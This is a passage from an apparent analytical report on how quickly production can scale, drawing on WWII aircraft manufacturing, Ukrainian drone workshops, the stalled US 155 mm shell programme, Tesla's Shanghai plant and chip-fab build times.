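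Many drawings were missing or wrong. In small factories, foremen kept much of the information in their heads, and engineers often changed a part by altering the tool that made it without correcting the drawing. Drawings also left out tolerances (how far a part may differ from its stated size) because companies assumed skilled workers would know them. A company full of newcomers could not work from such drawings, just as the Ohio engine makers could not work from the 80 British plans for the Liberty ship's engine. Nearly every airframe maker had to redo its drawings as it expanded or passed a design to another company. Redoing drawings is desk work, so AI might speed it up more easily than it could speed up toolmaking.

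Designs also kept changing because pilots found faults and the enemy improved. Engineers made 900 changes to the B-29, the largest American bomber of the war, after flight tests and before large-scale production began. North American spent about two million engineering hours revising the B-25 over five years. Chrysler had to make more than 6,000 changes to the Cyclone engines it built, which generated almost 50,000 change orders.

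Every design change risked stopping a production line. The armed forces therefore let factories build a standard version and flew the finished aircraft to 20 modification centres, where other workers installed the latest changes. This kept production going but wasted a lot of labour. A part that took minutes to install on the line could take hundreds of hours to install in a finished aircraft, often in the open air. In one case workers spent 8,000 hours modifying an aircraft that had taken 9,000 hours to build. The centres used between a quarter and a half of all the labour spent on building military aircraft, so counting only factory hours leaves out much of the work.

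### From machine tools to workers

The first shortages to limit production were of factories and machine tools. Some new buildings went up in as little as 30 days. Chrysler's builders saved steel by pouring reinforced concrete into movable forms, which they rolled along to shape the next part of the building. Putting a building to use took longer. Ilzetzki finds that each plant's spending on buildings best matches the floor space it reported in use nine months later. By one count, yearly output of machine tools rose 50-fold during the war, though that count probably starts from a very depressed year.

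Existing industry helped relieve this first shortage. The car industry built about 56% of the more than 800,000 aircraft engines made during the war. The refrigerator makers Frigidaire and Nash-Kelvinator built propellers, and Chrysler made nose sections and wing edges for the B-29. Subcontractors and licensees produced about half the weight of wartime aircraft, compared with 10% in 1940. A country without a large car industry would have had fewer spare engineers and machine shops.

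As more factories opened, materials ran short. A B-17 needed about 10 tons of aluminium, and US capacity to make the metal more than quadrupled between 1940 and 1943, mostly with Defense Plant Corporation money. Manufacturers caused some of the shortage by hoarding material to protect their own production.

Later, the main shortage was of workers. Other war industries were hiring too, and the armed forces kept drafting men out of the factories. Companies that had been reluctant to employ women hired them in large numbers, and women eventually made up about 40% of the aircraft workforce. Few of the new workers had built aircraft before, so engineers divided the work into simple steps and redesigned tools. A counterbalanced rivet gun, for example, let one person do a job that had needed two.

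The plants were busiest before output peaked. Ilzetzki measures how intensively a plant used its equipment by dividing the hours worked by the hours it would have reached if its busiest shift had run around the clock. In the typical airframe plant this share peaked at 52% at the end of 1942, compared with about 35% in peacetime. Average hours per worker fell from almost 50 a week in 1942 to about 45 in 1943. Between January 1942 and the output peak, the number of aircraft built per month rose about 3.5-fold, while working hours and floor space each rose about 2.5-fold. The plants were therefore building about 40% more aircraft with the same labour and space.

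### Willow Run

Ford's plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, was the boldest attempt to build aircraft the way the car industry built cars. It made the B-24, a four-engine bomber designed by Consolidated. Ford assembled about 6,800 complete aircraft and was the only company from outside the aircraft industry to do so in any quantity.

Ford broke ground in the spring of 1941 and finished its first complete B-24 bomber about a year and a half later, in the autumn of 1942. Drawings existed for only about 80% of the aircraft, and many contradicted each other, so Ford first had to redraw the whole plane. It replaced about 7,500 drawings with more than 20,000 that workers new to the trade could follow.

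Ford's plant produced almost nothing for its first two years, and at one point the government considered taking it over. Boeing was delivering 100 B-17s a month two years after its big order of 1940, but unlike Ford it already had a plant and workers that had built the aircraft. Ford blamed some of the delay on design changes, according to *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020), a study of wartime production costs. Changes were especially disruptive for Ford because a car maker normally freezes a design and then builds machines and a fixed sequence of work around it. The aircraft industry's older methods were slow, but workers could alter the next aircraft by hand without waiting for new machinery.

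Willow Run eventually reached high volume, finishing about one bomber an hour at its best in 1944, with few labour hours for each. By then the army had enough B-24s and wanted the larger, longer-range B-29, which the plant's tools did not fit. The armed forces had so many aircraft by 1944 that they were scrapping slightly damaged ones to make room for new ones. Ford's investment would have looked much better if the war had lasted longer or the B-24 had stayed in demand. A manufacturer gains from specialised tooling only if it can sell the same product for long enough after the tooling is ready.

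The B-17 shows that a plant could reach low labour hours per aircraft without starting over. Boeing cut its hours by almost nine-tenths between 1941 and 1944 while delivering bombers throughout. Both companies ended up with efficient lines, but only Boeing supplied large numbers while it was learning. The fall in hours looks large partly because the first aircraft were so inefficient to build. American manufacturing as a whole was less productive at the end of the war than in 1941.

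### Did bigger orders make plants more productive?

Historians often credit wartime urgency for gains like Boeing's. This is hard to test because the government chose where to send its orders. If it picked plants that were already improving, the plants with the most orders would also show the best productivity, even if the orders had not helped them. Ilzetzki found signs of this problem, since the production lines that had built the most aircraft by May 1945 were already more productive 16 months earlier.

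*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024), the published version of the study, uses changes in military strategy to deal with the problem. The data come from monthly reports that every airframe maker had to file with the Army Air Forces, which included the labour hours that went into the last aircraft delivered each month. They cover 61 plants and 83 models, in 204 plant-model combinations. The paper treats each combination as a production line and leaves out a few that were very small or short-lived.

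He sorts the aircraft into six types, such as bombers, fighters and transports. He then predicts each production line's monthly orders from the output of all other lines in the country making the same type. He assumes that the generals' choice between types did not depend on how well a particular factory was doing. In 1940 and 1941, for instance, fighters were in demand for the defence of Britain. Bomber orders rose after Pearl Harbor, and transport orders followed when ground campaigns began in Italy and on the Pacific islands. Fighter orders rose again in 1943 because unescorted bombers had proved too vulnerable, with Germany shooting down 60 of 376 on one raid on Schweinfurt.

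In simplified form, the main equation is

y(t+12) − y(t−1) = β × D(t) + controls

y is the logarithm of aircraft built per hour worked, t is the month, and D is the logarithm of the line's predicted orders. The controls include the line's production in the previous six months and allow for permanent differences between lines and for changes that affected all lines in the same month. β is roughly the percentage change in productivity a year after a 1% rise in orders.

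Ilzetzki estimates that 1% more orders raised aircraft produced per hour worked by 0.51% within a year. Total factor productivity, which also accounts for the plant's floor space and how intensively the plant used it, rose by 0.50%. The standard errors are 0.13 and 0.12 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be 50% smaller or larger. The paper's 2023 version put the increase at about a third of 1%.

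Productivity rose more with orders in plants that had less spare capacity. A 1% rise in orders raised aircraft per hour worked by 0.28% in plants that used their equipment less than the median plant at the start of the war, and by 0.52% in busier plants. If these estimates held for a doubling of orders, a busier plant would build about 1.43 times (2^0.52) as many aircraft per hour worked, and would need about 40% more labour to deliver twice as many aircraft. A plant with more spare capacity would build only about 1.2 times as many per hour worked and would need about 65% more labour.

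Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity" and attributes it to managers' choices. Car makers had used line production for decades, but it was expensive to introduce and unprofitable at peacetime volumes. A plant with idle machines could fill a larger order by running them longer, while a plant already paying overtime had much more to gain from changing its methods. Ilzetzki also found that busy plants moved about 10% of their production hours to outside suppliers in the six months after a rise in orders, while plants with spare capacity did not.

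There are reasons to doubt the exact figures. Without the strategy-based predictions, the estimated effect of a 1% rise in orders is 0.03%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Ilzetzki suggests that this simple estimate is too low because officials sometimes steered orders towards places with spare workers, where plants may have been less productive. That is possible, but the gap between the two estimates is so large that the result depends heavily on the assumption that strategy affected a line's productivity only through its own orders. The difference between busy and slack plants also becomes too uncertain to distinguish from zero when he measures how busy plants were in the previous year instead of at the start of the war. Overall, productivity grew slightly more between January 1943 and January 1945 in the plants that had started with slack, though the difference could be chance.

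Ilzetzki found almost no relationship between a line's productivity growth and employment growth at the centre that modified its aircraft. This suggests the gain did not come from passing extra work to the modification centres, which would not show up in the factory reports because these cover only the standard aircraft. Quality is a smaller worry here than with the Liberty ships, because he gives an aircraft a new model code at each major design change and compares each line only with itself.

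This suggests that large orders can make existing plants adopt better methods within about a year. It doesn't show that urgency would do the same for a whole economy, because the estimates compare production lines with one another in the same month and so exclude anything that affected all of them, such as a national shortage of aluminium. The gains also came from methods that other industries already knew, so a plant that already uses the best methods has less to gain from large orders.

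### Experience and the passage of time

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied how much of the fall in cost during the same production drive came from building more units, and how much would have come with time anyway. In peacetime the two are hard to separate, because output usually grows steadily and the total number of units built, on a logarithmic scale, rises almost in a straight line over time. But wartime orders rose steeply, levelled off and then fell. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and dropped sharply by the following spring, while the labour hours per car kept falling.

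Lafond and colleagues assume that a product's unit cost follows

c = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

where c₀ is a constant, Z is the number of units built so far, which they call experience, and t is time in months. The exponent b is the learning-curve exponent, and a is the rate at which cost would fall even if experience did not grow. The monthly percentage fall in cost is then approximately a plus b times the monthly percentage growth in experience.

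They estimated a and b from three sets of data. The first has 152 series of monthly labour hours, 124 for aircraft and the rest for ships and Ford products. The second has the unit costs of 523 military products at two dates, one early in the war and one late. The third has price indices for the contracts of the War Department's branches.

| Data | Average monthly fall in cost | Fall per doubling of experience | Monthly fall from time alone | Share of the fall due to time |
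|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 6.6% | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

In the labour data, experience grew by an average of 20.1% a month and b is 0.217, so experience accounts for about 4.4 points (20.1 × 0.217) of the 6.6% monthly fall. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and time mattered "in roughly similar proportions". That is a fair average of the three data sets, but experience looks about twice as important as time for aircraft, which dominate the labour data.

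These shares depend on a guess about how many units each manufacturer had built before the war. Lafond and colleagues tried other guesses and found that time's share could reach about 70%. The effect of experience on contract prices also disappears if each branch has its own time trend. More fundamentally, the data contain no measure of equipment, so Thompson's objection to the Liberty ship estimates applies here. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the causes behind what they call experience.

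The two studies disagree about how much the rate of production matters. Lafond and colleagues find that, once they allow for experience and time, the number of units built each month has almost no effect on cost. Ilzetzki finds that experience has only a brief effect once he allows for current production. He warns that his method can hardly distinguish the two, because a line with more orders this month will soon have built more units. Evidence from individual products is also mixed. Mishina found that productivity at Boeing stopped rising when production slowed, while Ford's armoured car kept improving after its output collapsed. According to *Revisiting the Flying Fortress Learning Curve*, Mishina's chapter on the B-17, Wright may not have cared whether he measured experience or the rate of production.

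If both experience and time reduce the labour needed per aircraft, a manufacturer that builds faster gets only part of the saving sooner. Suppose the labour estimates apply and a plant increases the number of aircraft it has built 1,024-fold, which is ten doublings. Experience alone would cut hours per aircraft to 22% of their starting level. With the time trend included, hours would fall to 13% if the plant took 24 months but only to 17% if it took 12, so each aircraft would need about 30% more labour on the faster schedule. A government at war would probably accept the extra labour if it could find the workers.

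However, both studies follow plants that were already delivering aircraft, so they cannot measure how much urgency shortened the wait for the first one. Even with Ford's engineers and the government's money, Willow Run took about a year and a half to finish its first bomber.

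## Drones and artillery shells since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 created sudden demand for two expendable weapons. Ukraine needed small drones. The United States and Europe needed 155 mm artillery shells, the standard round for NATO's heavy guns, to send to Ukraine and to refill their own stocks. Ukrainian drone makers increased output from workshop quantities to millions a year. The US Army planned to raise its shell output from about 14,000 a month to 100,000 by October 2025, but in March 2026 it was making 36,000 a month. A basic shell has no motors, camera or battery, so it is not obvious why shells should be harder to mass-produce than drones.

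### Ukraine's small drones

Most of Ukraine's drones are FPV (first-person-view) models. The pilot watches video from the drone's camera and usually flies it into the target, so the army has to replace its drones constantly. The output figures below are unaudited and don't all count the same kinds of drone.

| Year | Drones made in Ukraine | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | no usable count | – |
| 2023 | well under 1 million | inferred from a presidential promise |
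| about 2024 | over 2 million | outside estimate, FPV drones only |
| 2025 | about 4 million | unnamed analysts, air and sea drones |
| 2026 | 5–6 million | forecast by the same analysts |
| 2026 | 8–9 million | a soldier's account of the plan, FPV drones only |
| 2026 | 10 million a year | President Zelensky, in July |

The 2023 entry is based on Zelensky's first promise of a million drones a year. Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, reports that the promise met scepticism at the time, which suggests output was far lower. The figure of over 2 million comes from Denain and Rivière, who give no year, but it fits best around 2024.

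TechRadar's *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* attributes the estimates of 4 million for 2025 and 5–6 million for 2026 to independent military analysts. It also puts China's output at about 2 million drones a year. That is hard to reconcile with Denain and Rivière's estimate that the world made 16 million in 2025, so the article's other figures may also be unreliable.

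The highest numbers come from people with an interest in the answer. Zelensky gave his figure of 10 million together with a target of 20 million, and presumably meant the current rate of production, since the year was only half over. The range of 8–9 million comes from Yegor Firsov, a serving soldier and former member of parliament quoted in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). The article adds that Ukraine makes even more bomber and interceptor drones than FPV drones, which would put total output at about 17 million or more. That is far above Zelensky's figure, so the article probably means only that the 8–9 million doesn't include those drones.

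The Kyiv Independent's headline *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) is misleading. The ministry said that its procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, a rise of almost 270%, and had ordered 5.5 times as many. Both figures measure purchases, which could rise faster than production if the agency took over buying that army units and volunteers used to do, or if makers had been working below capacity.

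Even so, output seems to have at least doubled each year between 2023 and 2025. For 2026, the analysts' figures give an annual multiplier of 1.25 to 1.5. Zelensky's number gives 2.5, if it is comparable with theirs. Denain and Rivière estimate a wartime multiplier of only about 1.3 for FPV drones worldwide.

### How workshops made millions of drones

An FPV drone is a light frame with four electric motors, propellers, a battery, a camera, a radio and a small circuit board that steers it. Factories, mostly in China, already made these parts in large numbers for people who race drones or film with them. A Ukrainian workshop could order the parts, solder and screw them together, load software that hobbyists share freely, and test the result. The workshop needed benches and hand tools, and newcomers could learn much of the assembly within weeks.

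A workshop of this kind can start producing very quickly, so output can grow about as fast as new workshops find parts, people and buyers. Many can open at the same time, and if one fails, the army loses only a small part of its supply.

The product also changes quickly. When Russian forces jam the radio frequencies that a drone uses, its maker can switch to others, and some makers now control the drone through a thin optical fibre instead. Pilots tell the workshops what failed, and the workshops can change the next batch. Each drone usually flies only once, so nobody has to refit a fleet of older ones the way the American modification centres refitted bombers in the Second World War. According to UA.News, the defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment for purchase in the first eight months of 2026, about 190 a month. Nearly 91% came from Ukrainian companies. The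 count covers more than drones, but few armed forces approve new equipment nearly that fast in peacetime.

This variety makes specialised machinery harder to justify, because a model may be out of date before the tooling pays for itself. Ukrainian makers took the opposite approach to Ford, which spent years preparing its Willow Run plant to build one bomber very efficiently. The Ukrainian drones probably take more labour per unit than they would on a dedicated line, but the army got large numbers early.

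The main limit on this way of working is its dependence on other companies' factories. Ukrainian companies now make many of the frames and some of the radios, motors and electronics themselves. But motors need magnets and batteries need cells, and China dominates the supply of both. China has also restricted exports of some drone parts since September 2023, and Russian drone makers buy from many of the same suppliers. A workshop that makes its own motors has to buy machines, hold tolerances and train operators, as a factory does, so it grows more slowly. Denain and Rivière expect propellers, and possibly chips, to eventually limit drone output worldwide.

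Skilled labour is the other limit. People can quickly learn to assemble a drone, but radio engineering, electronics design and toolmaking take much longer to learn. Ukraine's army also wants people with these skills, and many others have left the country.

Officials put more weight on money. TechRadar reports that Mstyslav Banik, a deputy defence minister, told NATO parliamentarians that Ukraine could make 20 million military drones a year if its allies paid for them. He was asking for funds, so he had reason to overstate spare capacity. But his claim is consistent with the jump in deliveries in 2026, which came too fast for new factories to explain. The Kyiv Independent reports that €15.4 billion of the EU defence support available to Ukraine in 2026 was still unspent in October, so the allies' procedures may have been slower than the workshops.

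### Russia's main long-range drone plant

Russia's production of long-range attack drones was more centralised. The main type is the Geran-2, a version of Iran's Shahed-136 that can carry a warhead of about 50 kg for more than 1,000 km. Most come from one state-backed plant in the Alabuga special economic zone in Tatarstan, east of Moscow. Planning documents that leaked to the press in 2023 set a goal of 6,000 drones by September 2025, in three stages. Workers would first assemble kits from Iran, then make the airframes themselves and fit Iranian engines and electronics, and finally make nearly the whole drone in Russia.

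By mid-2025, Ukrainian military intelligence estimated output at more than 2,000 drones a month, so the plant seems to have comfortably beaten its plan. These numbers are rough because they come from leaked papers and an enemy's intelligence service. The only broader estimate, which TechRadar also attributes to Ukrainian intelligence, is that Russia makes 1.2 to 1.8 million drones of all kinds a year, nearly all of which must be small battlefield drones.

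The expansion of drone production at Alabuga was more like the Liberty ship programme than like Ukraine's workshops. Russia bought a finished foreign design, assembled parts made elsewhere while it prepared to make its own, and concentrated the work in one large plant that could make long runs of a stable product. The drone has a small piston engine, and much of its electronics comes from ordinary commercial suppliers abroad, so production could grow without Russia first creating every upstream industry. The plant still depends on imports, and a single large site is an easier target than hundreds of workshops. Ukrainian drones first struck Alabuga in April 2024.

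### The 100,000-shell target

In early 2022 American plants made about 14,000 155 mm shells a month, which Breaking Defense (2025) describes as just enough to cover what the Army and Marine Corps typically fired in training. The United States then sent Ukraine more than three million shells. By 2023 the plants had doubled their output to more than 28,000 a month, according to Shephard's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*. None of the big new plants had opened by then, so the early gains came mainly from existing sites.

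U.S. officials aimed higher as output grew. Defense Daily's *DoD On Track To Build 100,000 155mm Artillery Rounds Per Month* reports that the Army had been aiming for 80,000 155mm shells a month by 2025 when the Pentagon's acquisition chief, William LaPlante, said that 100,000 was possible by then. The U.S. Army's *Strengthened Army industrial base doubles artillery production*, from late 2023, gives an intermediate target of 60,000 a month by summer 2024, with the larger target conditional on $3.1 billion from Congress. Congress provided about $6 billion, double the request, according to Defense Daily.

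| Date of statement | Monthly output at the time | Date set for 100,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 28,000 | end of 2025 |
| Second half of 2024 | 40,000 | late 2025 |
| July 2025 | 40,000 | spring to mid-2026 |
| July 2026 | 36,000 | none |

The Army's statements in between were often too optimistic. In May 2024 Army Secretary Christine Wormuth was "confident" of reaching 100,000 by the end of the year, though the goal "could slip a month or two", Janes reported. If Janes has the date right, her target was a year ahead of the Army's schedule. In June 2025 the Army's armaments chief still expected to be only a few months late (Defense One, *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year*, 2025). A month later, Minadeo reported in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (2025) that output had not changed for nearly a year. In February 2026 Major General John Reim,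 who runs the ammunition programme, told lawmakers that in terms of deliveries he didn't "think we're that close" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

The best official account of US 155mm shell production is the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026). It found that monthly production had risen from 14,000 to 36,000 shells by March 2026, as quoted in Altman's *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (2026). An Army representative confirmed that the number was still current in July, according to Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję* (2026). That is lower than the 40,000 that the Army had been quoting since 2024. Output may have fallen, or the Army may have been quoting what the plants could produce in a good month.

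Production rose from 14,000 to 36,000 shells a month in 49 months, which is 1.26-fold growth a year, or a doubling every three years. Denain and Rivière estimate a multiplier of 1.7 for American and European shells together. At 36,000 a month, American plants would need almost seven years to replace the three million shells sent to Ukraine, even if the Army fired none. At 100,000 a month, they would need two and a half years.

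The Army spent $4.5 billion producing these shells between February 2022 and September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026). It has kept its production target. In June 2026, Miller-Meeks (2026) proposed in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* that Congress ask the Army for a progress report, and still described 100,000 a month as the minimum goal.

### Four plants for shell bodies

Shell makers heat a block of steel, press it into a hollow body, machine it to size and harden it. Another plant fills the body with explosive and packs the shell. Gun crews also need a fuze, a primer and a propelling charge, which often come from other plants. A shortage at any step limits the number of complete rounds.

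The Army was relying on four plants for the metal bodies. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the inspector general's figures for each:

| Plant | Planned bodies a month | Output in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |
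| Total | 101,000 | 46,000 |

Trouble upgrading equipment at Scranton, whose brick buildings are more than a century old, accounts for 20,000 of the missing shell bodies. Mesquite accounts for 30,000. The Army signed the Mesquite contract in November 2022 with General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, which also runs the two Pennsylvania plants, and spent $469 million on the site. The company proposed to buy machinery designed for an older shell, the M107, and adapt it to make the current M795, which is slightly longer and heavier. Officials knew the process was unproven and called it a "high-risk, high-reward" opportunity, but they expected adapting the available machines to be quicker than obtaining new ones.

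The company missed its first milestones within seven months. Wormuth opened the plant in May 2024, 18 months after the contract, about as long as Ford took to build Willow Run and finish its first bomber there. But by March 2026, 40 months after the contract, Mesquite had still not produced an acceptable body. Altman cites a Bloomberg report that General Dynamics will spend $200 million of its own money and replace machinery from Repkon, a Turkish partner, that had failed to meet the required standards. Nobody knows how long new M795 machines would have taken, but this attempt to shorten the critical path clearly lengthened it.

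The Army now plans to get 20,000 shell bodies a month from Mesquite and another 9,000 from other makers that it expects to be ready by December 2028. The inspectors complained that the Army had not explained how Mesquite would reach that rate. The three other plants were due to be making a combined 71,000 a month by September 2026. Even if these plans succeed, the programme will have taken about six years from the first contracts to reach 100,000 bodies a month, compared with the three years allowed by the original target.

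The shortfall in shell bodies looks like the main limit on output, although in March the body plants were making 46,000 a month, 10,000 more than the number of complete rounds. The gap could be a delay, since a body that leaves Scranton in March becomes a finished shell later. Filling or some other step could also have been limiting production. The inspectors found that the filling plants had missed their goal too.

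### Explosives, filling plants and gun barrels

In 2024, when the first new metal plant was just opening, Army officials had already identified explosives and propellant as the next problem. Reim said that if the goal slipped, the likely cause would be too little capacity to make the internal parts of the ammunition, according to Janes. Companies make these materials in chemical plants and cannot produce them on workbenches or in car factories. The Army is still developing a site in Kentucky for RDX and HMX, two high explosives, with almost $1 billion in the 2026 defence spending bill, according to ExecutiveGov's *Eighteen Munitions Plants in the Works, Trump Tells UN*.

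The filling plants have made more progress. The Army expects them to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, after it modernises its old plant in Iowa and adds new ones in Arkansas and Kansas. *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility* (Chambers, 2026) describes the opening of the Kansas plant, which will fill 12,000 shells a month at full capacity. Before the new plants existed, the Army depended on so few sites that its acquisition chief, Doug Bush, warned against "one building being the single point of failure".

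Another filling plant in Iowa gives an idea of how long a large new munitions plant takes even when money is available. The Army awarded the contract without competition in August 2025. Defense Daily's *MSM North America Awarded $632.5 Million* reports that construction will take up to 40 months and that the plant will start work in September 2029, about four years after the award. It will fill 36,000 shells a month, as many as the whole country was making when the inspectors reported. But the Army expects that by 2027 it will be able to fill far more shells than its body plants can supply, so more filling capacity won't raise output until those plants catch up.

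Firing more shells also wears out more gun barrels. Military Times' *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* (2026) reports that the Army makes its large barrels at only one plant, the Watervliet Arsenal in New York. A 2024 budget document estimated that Ukraine's heavy use of one American howitzer had created demand for more than 30 barrels a month, more than the arsenal could supply. In October 2026 the Army was asking companies whether they could make up to 10 a month within three years.

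European countries had similar trouble. In March 2023 EU governments promised Ukraine a million shells within a year. They had delivered about half by the deadline and reached the million in late 2024. Some of those shells came from stocks, so the deliveries are a poor measure of how much European factories were making. The European Commission also aimed for capacity to make two million shells a year by the end of 2025. Großwald's *European Ammunition and Energetics Capacity* (2026), which tracks the plants, found in November 2026 that Europe's capacity to forge shell bodies was growing faster than its supply of explosives and propellant. Deliveries were still far below the yearly output that companies had announced.

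### Why drones grew faster than shells

Drones are more complicated than artillery shells, but manufacturers in other industries had already solved the difficult parts. A thousand extra cameras for a drone workshop are a tiny share of a large civilian market. Only armed forces buy 155 mm shell bodies, so beyond a certain point, making more shells requires more forges and lathes that have no other use. Companies are reluctant to keep such machines idle between wars.

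In *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (2025), Loidolt of the US National Defense University compared four guided missiles that the United States had sent to Ukraine. He concluded that orders placed before the invasion, rather than emergency spending afterwards, explained which missiles' output increased. Output of the PAC-3 MSE, a modern air-defence missile that the Army had kept buying, doubled. Output of the Javelin anti-tank missile, whose production lines had been barely active, rose by only 14% from 2022 to 2024.

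The Stinger, a small anti-aircraft missile, fared worse. The United States had bought none for 18 years. Some of the missile's electronic parts were no longer sold, and most of the people who knew how to assemble it by hand had retired. The Pentagon signed a replacement contract within 20 days of getting the money in May 2022, but did not expect the first missiles from it before mid-2026. Loidolt warns that the four missiles he studied are not a random sample, and shells are much simpler. But his account fits the shell plants, most of which date from the Second World War.

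Plants that shape steel or mix explosives also have to add capacity in larger steps than drone makers do. A drone maker can add one workbench at a time, and each raises output as soon as someone starts working at it. A forging line produces nothing useful until heating, pressing, machining and hardening all work to specification. The Army planned to make 30% of its shell bodies at one new plant, so problems with a single unproven process deprived it of 30,000 a month.

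Ukraine's army could also take more risk with drones than the US Army could with shells. A drone that crashes on take-off wastes a few hundred dollars, but a shell that bursts inside the barrel can kill the crew. The US Army therefore tests the first pieces from a new line before it allows full production, whereas Ukraine's army could try a new drone model at the front and drop it if it failed. Ukraine was also fighting for survival, while the United States was refilling its stocks without converting civilian industry to war production as it had in 1942.

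American officials set aside many procurement rules, so those rules explain less of the gap than one might expect. The Army ordered shell bodies from the Canadian plant and from Mesquite without competition in November 2022, soon after the need became clear. Scranton officials told the inspectors that the lack of competition for Mesquite worried them. The Army's contracting command replied that nobody had raised the concern with the command and that the award had the proper approvals. A competition would have taken time, but it might have brought in a second company with a different process. Ukraine bought from many makers at once, which gave it some protection if one of them failed.

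Extra orders could increase Ukrainian drone production within months if the parts arrived. American shell makers got twice the funding that the Army had asked for, but then had to wait for machines and buildings. An actor with very capable AI might have predicted that wait more accurately and noticed sooner that the adapted machines in Texas would not work, but it would still have needed the forges. It could start making drones much sooner, but it would depend on the factories that make motors, magnets and batteries agreeing to sell to it.

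## New car plants, chip plants and AI data centres

When existing factories can't supply enough, an actor has to build new ones. The American shell plants took years, but the Army was expanding an industry that had been small for decades, and it chose an unproven process. Carmakers, chip makers and AI companies regularly build large sites, so their recent projects are a better guide to how quickly a rich and experienced builder can add capacity now.

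### Tesla's plant in Shanghai

Denain and Rivière use Tesla's Shanghai plant as a guide to robot factories because assembling a car is closer to assembling a humanoid than most factory work is. Tesla broke ground on 7 January 2019 on what was then "an expanse of muddy fields", according to Fortune's *Why Elon Musk’s New Shanghai Gigafactory Is Crucial for Tesla* (2019). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that day that he wanted to start production by the end of the year. Tesla was making trial cars eight months later and met his schedule.

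The project began earlier, in July 2018, when the parties signed the agreement, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *China-made Tesla Model Y Project was officially launched in Shanghai*. Lincoln Daily News' *Tesla CEO Musk breaks ground at Shanghai* (2019) reports that Tesla secured the land that October, then began hiring staff and buying building materials. Contractors prepared the ground in December. Trial production began about 14 months after the agreement. Tesla handed the first cars to its employees in December 2019, 17 months after the agreement, which is slightly longer than the Liberty yards took to deliver their first ships.

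Several things helped Tesla build its Shanghai plant quickly. It was already making the Model 3 in California, so it had a finished design and knew which machines it needed. It had also made some expensive mistakes there, and Musk had admitted that the first Model 3 line was too automated. The Chinese government let Tesla own the plant outright, whereas earlier foreign carmakers had to take a local partner or pay a 25% import tax. City officials backed the project, and the team went from permitting to the final electrical work in 168 working days, according to *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020) by PMI, an American association of project managers. Contractors also overlapped the stages, fitting out the inside before they had finished the outer walls, according to footage described in The B1M's *Progress on Tesla's Gigafactory in Shanghai Revealed* (2019).

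Once the design was ready, the time to the first car depended mainly on constructing the building, then installing and testing the production line inside it. Staff and suppliers mattered less. Denain and Rivière estimate that about 2,000 people can build a plant of this size and that two to three times as many run it. Most of those jobs need little advanced skill, so a company can train people during construction. Tesla imported many parts at first and switched to Chinese suppliers later, so it could start production without waiting for them.

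Suppliers and the workforce mattered more for volume. The first phase was meant to make up to 250,000 cars a year. Musk thought the plant could reach that rate by 2020, which some analysts considered too optimistic, according to The B1M. The pandemic forced the plant to close on 29 January 2020, weeks after it opened. Tesla made roughly 140,000 cars there in 2020 and 480,000 in 2021, after adding the Model Y. Annual output therefore grew about 3.4-fold in the second full year, and it passed the original target about two years after the first trial cars.

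Denain and Rivière give six to nine months as China's best case. Their main evidence is also Tesla's eight months, and they don't name a comparable plant that took six. The ten to twelve months they describe as more usual is a safer assumption for a company that has to negotiate with an ordinary city government.

Western builders usually need two years or more, but they can save some of that time by refitting an existing car plant. Denain and Rivière estimate that a full refit in the United States takes 6 to 10 months. They cite 8 to 10 months for Ford's 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, to switch from petrol to electric vehicles. A refit reuses the land, the building shell, the grid connection and many of the permits, and the workforce already lives nearby. That leaves the equipment, which engineers can order while the old line is still running, so the refit time doesn't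 include much of the preparation. Ford announced the Louisville conversion in August 2025 and promised the first electric truck for 2027, so the planned wait from decision to first truck was more than a year. The owner also loses the plant's output during the refit. In China, where new plants go up in under a year, refitting seems to save little time.

### Chip plants

A chip plant, or "fab", takes about twice as long. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used an industry database to time 635 entirely new fabs built between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. Japan was fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea at 620.

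| Place | Average days, 1990–2020 | Average days, 2010–2020 | New fabs, 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 654 | 642 | 27 |
| China | 701 | 675 | 95 |
| United States | 736 (all the Americas) | 918 | 22 |

In the last of these decades, an American fab took about nine months longer to build than a Taiwanese one. In the 1990s the gap was less than two months, with American fabs taking 665 days and Taiwanese fabs 610. China built even its largest fabs quickly. The 32 that can each start at least 100,000 wafers a month (silicon discs that each hold many chips) took 655 days on average. No company built a new fab that large in the United States in those thirty years.

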